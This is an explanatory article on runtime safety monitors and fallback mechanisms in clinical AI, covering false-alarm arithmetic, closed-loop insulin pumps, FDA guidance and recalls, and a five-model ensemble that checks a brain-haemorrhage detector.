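# Runtime safety monitoring and fallback mechanisms in deployed clinical AI

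## What a runtime monitor and a fallback do

Clinical AI systems learn patterns from medical data and use them to help diagnose, predict or treat illness. Some mark suspected bleeding on a brain scan, and some adjust an insulin dose every few minutes. Others warn that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers test these systems before release, but testing cannot find every mistake, and patients, equipment and working habits change afterwards. Runtime safety monitoring means checking for mistakes while a system is in use.

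A runtime monitor checks a system's inputs, outputs or behaviour during use and signals when something is wrong. The clinical AI model it monitors is called the primary model. A fallback is an action, such as giving a preset dose or having a doctor review the case, that designers or clinicians prepare in case the monitor signals a problem or the system fails.

Many clinical systems have little runtime monitoring and few fallbacks. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute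 for human-centred AI, many radiology tools have so little monitoring that clinicians must work out for themselves which outputs to trust.

### From the signal to the return to normal use

Suppose a hospital runs a program that recalculates every patient's risk of deterioration each hour. A monitor counts how many of the expected vital signs and blood results have arrived. If more than a third are missing, a rule marks the score as unreliable. The screen then shows no score, and the nurses go back to the ward's ordinary observation chart. Later an engineer repairs the data feed, and a senior nurse agrees to turn the score back on.

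Every case in this field follows that chain of a signal, a rule, a prepared response and a decision to resume. A weakness in any step makes the other steps less effective. A survey of robot safety, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), lists what designers should record for each condition they monitor: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person or body with authority to resolve the event. The deadline matters because a correct warning is useless once it is too late to act safely.

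People tend to neglect the return to normal use after a fallback. The robot survey recommends resuming only after someone has resolved the original condition and reauthorized the system, and limiting repeated automatic restarts. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to software that coordinates hospital discharges and referrals. Before a changed threshold takes effect, staff test it in "shadow mode", where the software drafts actions but carries none out, and clinicians review the results. The design has run only on past records and simulated patients so far.

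A monitor can also fail because its data are stale, its thresholds are wrong, or it warns so often that staff stop reading the warnings. Wu and colleagues' supervisor fails closed, meaning that it authorises nothing if it cannot verify its rules or write to its log. This prevents unchecked actions, but a fault in the supervisor also halts the work.

### What a monitor can read

A runtime monitor can check inputs before the primary model produces any output. This check can find missing values, corrupted images, or a patient outside the group the developer designed the tool for, such as a child whose scan goes to software for adults. It cannot show how the model will handle an input that passes.

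A model's internal state is the set of numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. Guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency names it as a target for monitoring, along with inputs and outputs. The reason, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), is that an image can look valid and the output can be confident even when the internal features that a sound prediction relies on are absent. In medicine, a practical obstacle is that the FDA-cleared radiology models in clinical use are black boxes, so a hospital cannot inspect their internal workings, as Fang, Johnston and colleagues point out in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025).

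Outputs are easier to obtain. A monitor can check an answer against a fixed rule (such as a maximum dose), the model's previous answers, or other models' answers. It can also read the confidence score that many models attach to a prediction. However, a wrong answer can have a high confidence score, and several models can make the same mistake.

Only patient outcomes show directly whether a prediction came true, and they arrive late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. For a model that predicted transfer to intensive care, the true answer was typically known after 24 to 72 hours. For a diagnostic model in outpatient clinics, it took two to eight weeks. But missing and delayed inputs were visible when each prediction was made. This is why monitors often track changes in the data as a stand-in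 for accuracy, a practice that Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, their review of 136 works.

Outcomes are also flawed evidence of a model's accuracy because its warnings can change them. If a sepsis warning prompts early antibiotics and the patient stays well, the warning looks mistaken in the record. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter what they predict, discusses one remedy, which is to give a hold-out group of patients standard care whatever the model predicts. This is hard to do when the model predicts death or readmission, because it means withholding help that the model might have prompted.

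### Errors and anomalies

Many monitors measure how far a new input lies from the training data and reject it if it is too far away, on the assumption that a model is right on familiar inputs and wrong on unfamiliar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed why this assumption can mislead. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it gives the correct answer. A perfect monitor would accept everything inside that set and reject everything outside it. An anomaly detector instead accepts inputs that resemble the training data, so it accepts some that the model gets wrong and rejects some that the model gets right.

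An anomaly detector may reject a head scan taken at an odd angle because it is unlike anything in the training data, even though it shows a large bleed that the model finds easily. The detector would also accept a well-taken scan of an ordinary patient in which the bleed is so small that the model misses it. The missed bleed is the more serious failure, because the absence of a warning can reassure the doctor.

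There is no clear point at which an input becomes strange. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of everyday photographs in steps. A classifier that was right on 94% of the originals was right on 80% after the first step, 55% after the second and 38% after the third. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to strangeness, because a model can be unsure about an ordinary case that is borderline.

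In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a program that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. When they added a low level of visual noise, the program failed on 32% of images. A monitor of image properties such as brightness rejected nearly every image, including all the errors and nearly all of the 68% that the program had handled correctly. A monitor of the model's internal features caught only about one error in eight. On the normal test images, both monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the one on internal features wrongly rejected fewer than half as many correct results. Anomaly detection is therefore useful against gross faults, but its score at spotting strange inputs is a poor guide to how many errors it will stop.

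### One case or a whole population

Some monitors check, case by case, whether an output should be used for the patient at hand. Others check weeks or months of cases to see whether the system still performs as it did when the hospital installed it. This second kind, called population-level monitoring, exists mainly because of dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives.

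Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, classify dataset shift by what changes. The patients may differ, as when a model trained on elderly people is used on younger ones. The disease may become more common, as in an outbreak, or the link between findings and diagnosis may change, as when new guidelines give the same test results a different label. They distinguish these changes, which usually reduce performance gradually, from a single bad input, such as an unreadable image, which can cause a serious error at once.

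A model's performance can decline gradually without the decline being visible in any one case. Kopanitsa studied a system that predicts intensive-care transfer. In the first six months, its ability to rank patients by risk barely changed, going from 0.82 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its calibration, the match between predicted risks and the frequency of actual events, had already worsened. The calibration slope, ideally 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later to 0.71, although nobody had altered the model. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics, which suggests that a hospital should monitor its data feeds at least as closely as its patient mix. The study covers four systems in one organisation and shows only an association, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

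Population-level monitoring can show that performance has fallen, but it rarely explains why one patient's case went wrong. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) makes this argument and proposes case reviews modelled on surgeons' conferences about deaths and complications. Population-level monitoring also comes too late for the patients whose results revealed the problem. In the ClinGuard design, a trend over many cases can reduce what the software may do without human approval, but only a signal from an individual case can stop an action already under way. The same readings can be used to monitor both individual cases and the population. Fang and colleagues, whose monitor compares a brain-scan model with five others, suggest tracking the rate of agreement over days, weeks and months, because an unusual change may point to dataset shift.

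### Kinds of fallback

A device that cannot simply stop treatment can switch to a preset one. An insulin pump, for example, can return to a dose schedule that a clinician programmed earlier. Closed-loop devices measure a body variable and automatically adjust treatment in response. For these devices, regulators use the narrower term "fallback mode" for the state a device enters when it stops operating because of a detected fault. A device can also repeat its last valid decision, which works for a brief gap in the data but becomes riskier as the patient's condition changes.

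The system can also switch to another model, usually a simpler one that needs fewer inputs or that engineers have checked more thoroughly. Control engineers call a version of this the Simplex architecture. In digital health, the aim may simply be to keep the service running. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes Oralytics, an oral-health app that used a decision prepared in advance whenever its algorithm could not retrieve the data it needed.

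Clinician review is the most common fallback for diagnosis, but it is easy to overrate because the clinician needs time, training and enough information to act. The robot survey lists what a handover should convey, including the current state, the hazard, the available actions and the time remaining. Showing the clinician the AI's doubtful answer may do harm, so a doctor who reads the scan before seeing that answer is a better safeguard. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

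In abstention, the system gives no answer on a case, which then goes to a person or another test. Shutdown removes the system for everyone and makes sense when the fault may affect every case. Neither is automatically safe, because a robot supporting a person cannot just stop, and someone with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. Choosing a fallback means asking what happens to the patient while the AI is out of use.

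### The arithmetic of false alarms

A false alarm is a monitor's warning about a correct output. Each one takes up a clinician's time or interrupts a treatment that was going well, and how many occur depends heavily on how often the primary model errs.

Suppose a model processes 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A monitor catches 80% of the errors, so it flags 40 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 95 false alarms. Staff receive 135 warnings, about 30% of which are correct. The other 865 cases go through without a warning, and 10 of them are wrong. That is an error rate of about 1.2%, compared with 5% across all 1,000 cases.

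Now give the same monitor a better model, one that errs on only 1% of cases.

| Per 1,000 cases | Model errs on 5% | Model errs on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught (80%) | 40 | 8 |
| Correct outputs wrongly flagged (10%) | 95 | 99 |
| Total warnings | 135 | 107 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 30% | 7.5% |
| Cases accepted | 865 | 893 |
| Errors among accepted cases | 10 | 2 |

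The monitor is no worse than before, but only about one warning in 13 is now right. Correct outputs outnumber errors by so much that false warnings on even a small percentage of them far exceed the number of errors caught. To bring the share of warnings that are right back to 30%, the monitor would have to flag only about 2% of correct outputs instead of 10%. A hospital that buys a more accurate model may therefore need a more selective monitor, or its staff will learn to ignore the warnings.

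When unsafe outputs are rare, a monitor can also agree with clinicians on most outputs and still miss every unsafe one. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which an automatic checker agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 AI-written notes. In the other 10, it passes five unsafe notes and flags five safe ones. The checker has caught 45 of the unsafe notes if there are 50 in total, but none if there are only five.

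Real monitors face the same trade-off. In the runway experiment, the program failed on about 202 of every 1,000 normal test images. Three monitors in sequence caught 97 of those failures but also rejected 311 images that the program had handled correctly, so fewer than one in four rejections was right. Dario and colleagues conclude that such losses are still too high for safety-critical use. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Many false alarms may be acceptable where a missed error could kill, but they are not acceptable for routine paperwork.

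A checker cannot refer failures that it does not recognise, such as the 10 errors among the 865 accepted cases in the worked example. Abou Mrad and colleagues call for clinicians to review a random sample of unflagged cases to find such failures. These reviews are needed more when software works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that the usual audits of disagreements disappear once no radiologist reads the images, and it suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. The sample must be large, because 100 accepted cases in the worked example would contain only about one error on average.

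### Estimating a risk and guaranteeing a limit

Risk quantification means estimating how likely an output is to be wrong or harmful, with no guarantee that the estimate is accurate. A program might attach a 5% chance of error to a scan result, which helps a doctor decide which scans to reread first. But the estimate can be badly off. Kopanitsa measured a decline in calibration, which shows how estimates can become unreliable even when the model stays the same.

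A guarantee is a claim that a specified error rate or safety limit will hold if listed assumptions are true. For example, the claim might be that no more than 5% of accepted results will be wrong in the long run, as long as new patients resemble those whose cases set the threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from past cases with known answers, can support guarantees of this general kind. Guarantees can also apply to the monitor itself. Dolin and colleagues want monitoring methods with explicit limits on how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

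Guarantees depend heavily on their assumptions. A mathematical proof that a dose will stay within safe limits is only as reliable as its description of the patient's body, and a statistical guarantee can fail when new patients differ from earlier ones, a problem called dataset shift. Even a valid guarantee about an average does not identify which patients will receive wrong results. Unlike an estimate, a guarantee comes with a list of conditions that someone can check, and a hospital that relies on the guarantee must keep checking them while the system is in use.

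## Insulin pumps and other closed-loop devices

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells absorb glucose from the blood, so they must take it as a medicine. Too little insulin raises blood glucose and, over hours, can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. Doctors usually aim to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

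Fallbacks are hard to design for insulin pumps that adjust their own doses. Patients need some insulin almost constantly, a modest excess is dangerous, and a fault may occur while everyone in the house is asleep.

### From sensor to pump

A closed-loop insulin system has a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose, a control algorithm that calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump that infuses it. The algorithm runs on the pump or on a phone and adjusts the basal rate, which is a steady background flow of insulin. Most commercial systems are "hybrid", meaning users still enter their meals so that the pump can give a larger dose, called a bolus.

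Many of these algorithms use model predictive control. A mathematical model of the body forecasts glucose levels, and the algorithm picks the insulin rate that should bring glucose to the target. The system in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed-loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015) recalculated the rate every 12 minutes, and newer systems do so every five or ten minutes. Some systems also adapt to the patient. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G bases its basal rates largely on the insulin the patient needed over the previous five to seven days, according to *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*.

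Insulin infused under the skin keeps working for hours. The algorithm must therefore account for insulin that is still active, or it will add more each time the glucose reading is high. Stopping the pump is also a limited fallback, because the insulin already in the body continues to act.

Other devices have the same design. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists anaesthesia machines that adjust the drug dose based on brain activity, ventilators that adjust oxygen based on blood oxygen saturation, and infusion systems that adjust drug doses based on blood pressure.

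### When a part of the loop fails

In *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2017) describe a system they were about to test in patients' homes. If sensor readings stop, the pump starts its preprogrammed basal rate, an estimate of what the person usually needs at that time of day, within 30 minutes. The time limit matters because the algorithm's last rate may have suited only that moment. The algorithm may have cut insulin to zero to stop glucose falling, or raised it well above normal to correct a peak, and either rate would do harm if it continued for hours.

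Wrong readings are harder to catch than missing ones. If the sensor reads too high, the algorithm gives too much insulin while the data feed looks normal. Participants in both studies therefore compared the sensor with a finger-prick test before certain meals and recalibrated it if it read more than 54 mg/dL too high. A check at supper can't catch a sensor that starts to drift overnight.

When the algorithm runs on a separate device, the pump can lose its radio link to it while both still work. Earlier closed-loop systems then delivered the preprogrammed basal rate (Bally et al.). This fallback can undo a correct decision. If the algorithm has suspended insulin because it predicts low glucose and the link then fails, the pump returns to its usual rate when the patient needs no insulin.

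Something like this may have happened in the home trials that Thabit and colleagues pooled, in which 24 adults and 16 adolescents used the system overnight. Two adults had severe hypoglycaemia. In both cases, the algorithm had suspended insulin, and the wireless link to the pump then failed an hour before the episode. If the pumps then returned to their preset rates, the fallback restarted insulin that the algorithm had withheld. Even so, the fallback was probably not the only cause, because one participant had been unusually active that day and the other had probably received extra insulin by mistake while changing the infusion set. Both recovered fully.

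In the system that Bally and colleagues described, the pump receives the sensor signal directly and can suspend insulin at low glucose even when the phone running the algorithm is out of range. This protects the patient when the connection to the phone is lost, but only while the sensor works.

**The algorithm reaches its delivery limit.** Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, tested a closed-loop system on hospital patients with diabetes other than type 1 who were having planned surgery. They capped the basal rate at three times the preset value and suspended insulin when glucose fell below about 79 mg/dL. With a preset rate of 0.8 units an hour, the cap would be 2.4. If illness raised the patient's need to 3 units an hour, the algorithm would stay at 2.4 and glucose would keep rising.

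A closed-loop system can deliver insulin at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the glucose target, even when every component is working. A monitor that checks only for broken parts gives no warning in that case. The FDA recommends that the system tell the user when this happens. Some systems go further, such as the Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump that leaves automated mode after glucose has stayed high for a set time. Tying the cap on delivery to the preset rate also has a weakness, because if a clinician sets that rate at half of what the patient needs, the cap is half as high as intended.

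Even with these limits, patients in the closed-loop group spent 76% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 61% for those on ordinary pumps. But the trial had only 49 participants, which Ma and colleagues note was too few to detect rare events such as severe hypoglycaemia.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's guidance of September 29, 2023 on closed-loop devices makes recommendations, and manufacturers may meet the law in other ways. Much of it refers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers in medical equipment. The FDA takes its definition of fallback mode from that standard, and the definition does not specify what the device must do once a detected fault has stopped it. Manufacturers have to choose the response, and the FDA notes that what is safe depends on the patients, the place of use and how staff work.

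In the guidance, "entrance criteria" means the information about the patient, device and surroundings that a system needs before it begins automated treatment. An insulin system might need a working sensor, the patient's weight and a recent record of doses. "Exit criteria" means the information the device gives the user when an automated mode ends. The FDA also wants manufacturers to define when a device switches between modes and to show the user which mode is running.

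The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider several limits on drug delivery while the loop is working. These are upper and lower limits on the amount delivered, a limit on the total over time (including drug that the body has not yet responded to), and a limit on how fast the delivery rate can change. Its example is a machine that supplies oxygen and anaesthetic gas and keeps the oxygen at or above 21%, the share in ordinary air.

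The guidance gives switching to an open loop as an example of how a device can respond to a fault it cannot resolve, such as a disconnected sensor. The device continues the drug at a preset level and notifies the user. It should also show how much drug it gave in automatic mode, the history of the vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. Before the loop resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, a patient who had injected insulin by hand could receive a second dose because the algorithm had no record of the first.

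If a fallback depends on a person, the FDA wants manufacturers to consider how long that person needs to react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. Manufacturers should then verify that users can carry out the fallback. This is harder than checking that an alarm sounds, because a sleeping patient must wake, understand the message and act, perhaps after months of rarely running the pump manually.

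The guidance also covers the danger that a loop that works well can hide a patient's deterioration. A device that holds blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug can keep the pressure alarm from sounding as the patient gets worse. The FDA therefore recommends showing the user the current and earlier doses. It also recommends logging every change of mode (including each entry into fallback), the number of adjustments, and any intervention by a clinician. Investigators can use the log to work out what went wrong after an injury.

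The guidance covers machine learning only briefly. The FDA states that it does not intend to give specific recommendations on it and asks manufacturers to discuss their designs and test plans with the agency. It still expects them to describe the model and its training, and to show that the patients in the training data represent the intended patients. The FDA has since added a notice to the guidance about quality-management rules that took effect on February 2, 2026, but left the statement on machine learning unchanged.

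### How often the loop stops

The fullest count of exits from closed loop comes from *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022), a trial that followed 157 people aged 14 to 75 for about 90 days, without a comparison group. Participants spent 94.9% of the time in closed loop and left it 1.2 times a week on average. They were therefore outside closed loop for about 8.6 hours a week, or roughly seven hours per exit if exits account for all of that time.

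About a quarter of the exits happened between midnight and 6 am, which the trial defined as night. Those hours make up a quarter of the day, so exits were about as frequent per hour at night as in the daytime. On average, each person had a night-time exit about every three weeks.

The most common reasons for exiting automation were users turning it off (0.3 exits a week), a missed calibration (0.3) and an expired sensor (0.2). The calibration and sensor exits happened after a temporary state called "Safe Basal" had timed out. A device can predict when a sensor will expire, so a prompt before bedtime could move some of these exits to the daytime.

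Nobody in the main phase of the trial had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, but Carlson and colleagues had excluded people with recent severe hypoglycaemia and people who do not feel their glucose falling. They also required each participant to have a caregiver in the same building at night. Both adults who had severe hypoglycaemia in the 2015 analysis had a history of not noticing low glucose. The later trial therefore excluded the people most at risk from a bad fallback.

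A fallback that starts too easily can also lead people to abandon the automation. With Medtronic's earlier MiniMed 670G, adolescents spent a median of only 76% of the time in automated mode. Users who gave up the system cited its exits from that mode and its calibration requests among their reasons.

Newer equipment stays in closed loop for more of the time. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*, a 2025 trial of the 780G with an all-in-one sensor, reports that adults spent 96.6% of the time in closed loop. That leaves 5.7 hours a week outside it, but this figure does not show how many separate exits there were. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 28 randomised trials that found similar rates of severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis across the main commercial systems.

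### When the monitor is the fault

Several recent recalls involve pumps whose safety checks malfunctioned. Among these, the Tandem Mobi, a small pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care, accounts for the most injuries. It suspends delivery when it detects an occlusion, a blockage that stops insulin from flowing. Some pumps detected blockages that did not exist, and delivery stayed off until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026). The FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

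The number of reports depends on how many pumps are in use and how readily people report injuries, so it doesn't give an injury rate. It is clear, though, that a runtime monitor raised a false alarm and the fallback stopped a drug the patient needed.

An earlier fault in the Mobi involved the vibration motor that alerts the user. The pump's software checks the electric current through the motor, and some versions detected a motor failure that had not happened. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025), the pump then stopped all insulin delivery and cut its connection to the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 4, 2025. Losing vibration alerts is a real problem, but the pump's response also cut off the glucose readings that would have shown the lack of insulin.

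A speaker problem in Tandem's t:slim X2 insulin pump could trigger an error that stopped insulin delivery. *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025), a news item from the American College of Physicians, lists 700 reported adverse events and 59 injuries. It also covers a recall of receivers for Dexcom glucose sensors, whose speakers might not sound when glucose was dangerously low or high. Together, the two faults show a design tradeoff. If a pump keeps running with a broken speaker, its user may sleep through a warning, but if it shuts down, the user loses insulin.

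Other recalls concern the automation itself. In February 2025 Tandem began warning customers about software that misjudged glucose trends after a gap in the sensor signal. The error occurred when glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, and it could make the pump give too much or too little insulin. The danger arose when normal use resumed and the algorithm had to fill in what it had missed. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers 85 Mobi pumps. A copy of an FDA report on the site itsrecalled describes another software defect, from August 2025, that could cause an unexpected automatic bolus. The FDA considered serious harm from it unlikely.

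Tandem told users affected by the February fault to turn off the automation immediately and let the pump deliver their programmed profile. This was a sensible response to a faulty algorithm, but its safety depended on whether each user's profile was still right.

### A night on the wrong preset rate

Every current closed-loop system returns to the user's preset basal rate when the loop fails, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians can set this rate with fasting tests of 6 to 12 hours, but more often they adjust it based on glucose readings. The rate may then stay the same for months between clinic visits, even in children, whose insulin needs change quickly.

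Gasca Garcia and colleagues analysed about 45 days of records from each of 12 adults. They removed the glucose peaks that probably came from meals and measured how much glucose drifted in each remaining hour. Glucose should stay level when the basal rate is correct, but the typical hourly change ranged from a fall of 25.5 mg/dL to a rise of 46 mg/dL. They judged the basal rate incorrect in 286 of 288 hourly slots. Because their standard was no change, the size of the drift is more informative than this count. The sample is small and the method can mistake other peaks for meals, but drifts of this size are large enough to matter over a night.

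A hypothetical patient needs 0.8 units of insulin an hour to keep glucose steady overnight, and each extra unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. Six months ago a clinic set the pump's preset rate at 1.1 units an hour, which was right then, but the patient has since lost weight. The closed loop has reduced the insulin every night and kept glucose steady, so nobody has noticed that the preset rate is now too high. At midnight the sensor expires with glucose at 120 mg/dL, and the pump returns to the preset 1.1 units an hour.

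In a simple model, glucose after *t* hours is

120 + 50 × (0.8 − *r*) × *t*,

where *r* is the rate that the pump delivers. The excess of 0.3 units an hour lowers glucose by 15 mg/dL every hour. The table compares this with a preset rate that is too low and with stopping insulin altogether.

| Time | Preset too high (1.1 units/hour) | Preset too low (0.4 units/hour) | Insulin stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
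| Midnight | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 am | 90 | 160 | 200 |
| 4 am | 60 | 200 | 280 |
| 6 am | 30 | 240 | 360 |

*Glucose in mg/dL*

With the high preset rate, glucose falls below the target range at about 3:20 am and could be life-threatening by morning. In a real body, the fall would probably slow as the liver released stored glucose, and insulin's delayed action would make all three lines curve. The pump has worked exactly as programmed and no component has failed since the sensor expired, so the harm comes from the fallback.

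The FDA asks manufacturers to consider reaction time. In the example, an alarm at midnight gives the patient a little over three hours to replace the sensor, check a finger-prick reading or eat something, but a patient who sleeps through the alarm loses that time.

An outdated preset rate can go unnoticed for months in a closed loop because the algorithm corrects the error every day. The error can still be found in the pump's log, for example if the algorithm has delivered about 0.8 units an hour every night for a month and the preset rate is 1.1. Clinicians could use the log to update the preset rate before the pump has to fall back on it. Gasca Garcia and colleagues propose recalculating the rate from 45 days of data, but so far their method only detects errors in the rate and does not recommend a new one.

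### Neither stopping nor continuing is always safe

In the table, stopping insulin is much worse than continuing at a correct rate. The comparison changes if the same patient goes to bed after hard exercise with glucose at 80 mg/dL and one unit too much insulin still active from supper. That unit will lower glucose by 50 mg/dL, to 30, even if the pump delivers the correct 0.8 units an hour. Suspending the pump for 75 minutes withholds one unit and roughly cancels the excess. But if the suspension lasts all night, glucose climbs for hours and ketoacidosis becomes a risk.

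The safe action depends on the last glucose reading, whether glucose is rising or falling, the insulin still active and how long the fault will last. A pump without a sensor signal has at best old values for the first two. Stopping the pump after every fault protects patients whose glucose is falling but harms those who need insulin, and continuing after every fault does the reverse. The false occlusion alarms and lost radio links could therefore cause opposite injuries. The recalled pumps withheld insulin that patients needed, while those in the 2015 trials may have delivered insulin that patients needed to avoid.

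Other closed-loop devices present the same choice with less time to make it. If an anaesthesia system loses its brain signal, stopping the drug may let the patient wake during surgery, while continuing at a fixed rate may lower blood pressure too far. An infusion that supports blood pressure cannot simply stop either, and a fixed rate may be wrong within minutes if the patient starts to bleed. In an operating theatre, however, a clinician is already present, so handing over control may work well, though it would be unsafe for a patient asleep at home.

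Designers can reduce the risk by combining actions and putting a time limit on each. A pump can continue the preset rate but suspend it when a direct sensor reading is low. It can suspend insulin for a fixed period, then resume unless a new reading shows glucose is still low. It can also start from the rates the patient has needed recently, or hand control to a backup algorithm with mathematically checked dose limits. Each option still depends on a working component, such as the sensor, the dose record or the alarm.

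When all of those safeguards fail, only a person can help. Bally and colleagues planned for this by admitting only participants who lived with someone who could call for emergency help and was trained to inject glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose, but many people who use these pumps at home live alone.

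## A brain-haemorrhage detector checked by five other models

Bleeding inside the skull, or intracranial haemorrhage, is an emergency that doctors diagnose with a head CT scan. Many hospitals run commercial software that searches each scan for blood and alerts the radiologist if it finds any. The fallback is the radiologist, who reads the scan anyway and can ignore the software. It is harder to know when to ignore it, because hospitals buy these detectors as closed products and most methods of estimating a model's uncertainty need access to the model itself.

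### Uncertainty methods that need access to the model

An image classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares several measures of uncertainty on retinal images. The simplest is 1 minus the largest probability. If a detector gives a bleed a probability of 95%, its uncertainty is 5%.

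Softmax probabilities are often too confident, so developers calibrate them, commonly by temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number *T* before the softmax step. Developers choose *T* using past cases with known answers, so that, for example, outputs with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. If the raw scores are 3 for "bleed" and 0 for "no bleed", softmax gives a 95% probability of a bleed. Setting *T* to 2 lowers this to 82%. In a yes-or-no detector, temperature scaling changes neither the answers nor the ranking of cases by confidence, so it corrects the percentages but doesn't make errors easier to identify.

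Calibration may worsen when a model is used at another hospital. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies, only 19 of which measured calibration. The median calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.08 on the developers' own test data and 0.17 when the data changed, for example because the images came from another manufacturer's scanner.

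Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through a network many times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. If 49 of 50 runs find a bleed, the answer is stable, but if only 30 do, it is doubtful. A deep ensemble is several copies of one network, each trained from a different random starting point. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, explains that disagreement among the copies measures uncertainty.

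Temperature scaling needs the detector's probabilities, Monte Carlo dropout needs the network itself, and a deep ensemble needs the detector's design and training data. A hospital may have none of these. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) evaluates Aidoc software for finding blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists using it see a single yes-or-no flag per scan, and the exported data held nothing more. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage* (2026) tests four haemorrhage detectors at a hospital in Seoul. Three of them also give a probability. A hospital could recalibrate that probability on its own past scans, but it still could not use the other two methods.

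### How the five models check the detector

Fang and colleagues at Stanford University designed the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) for closed detectors and described it in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025. The monitor needs only the scan and the detector's yes-or-no answer. It consists of five neural networks of different sizes from two widely used design families, ResNet and DenseNet. The researchers trained each network separately to find brain bleeds, using 18,370 head scans from a public competition.

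When a scan arrives, the detector and the five models analyse it in parallel. Each model processes overlapping blocks of 30 slices, averages its probabilities and outputs yes or no. The monitor then counts how many of the five outputs match the detector's. If three match, agreement is 60%.

In a deep ensemble, by contrast, the copies share the monitored model's design and training data. Disagreement between the Stanford monitor's models and the detector is only indirect evidence that the detector's output is uncertain or wrong.

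The monitor converts the count into a confidence rating, using different thresholds for positive and negative answers.

| Models that agree with the detector | Detector reports a bleed | Detector reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 (100%) | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 (60–80%) | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 1 or 2 (20–40%) | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
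| 0 (0%) | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that the radiologist sees the rating as green, yellow or red. Green means the radiologist can rely on the output more than usual, and yellow means treating it with the usual caution. If the rating is red, the radiologist sets the output aside and reads the scan by the ordinary protocol, perhaps with a second opinion.

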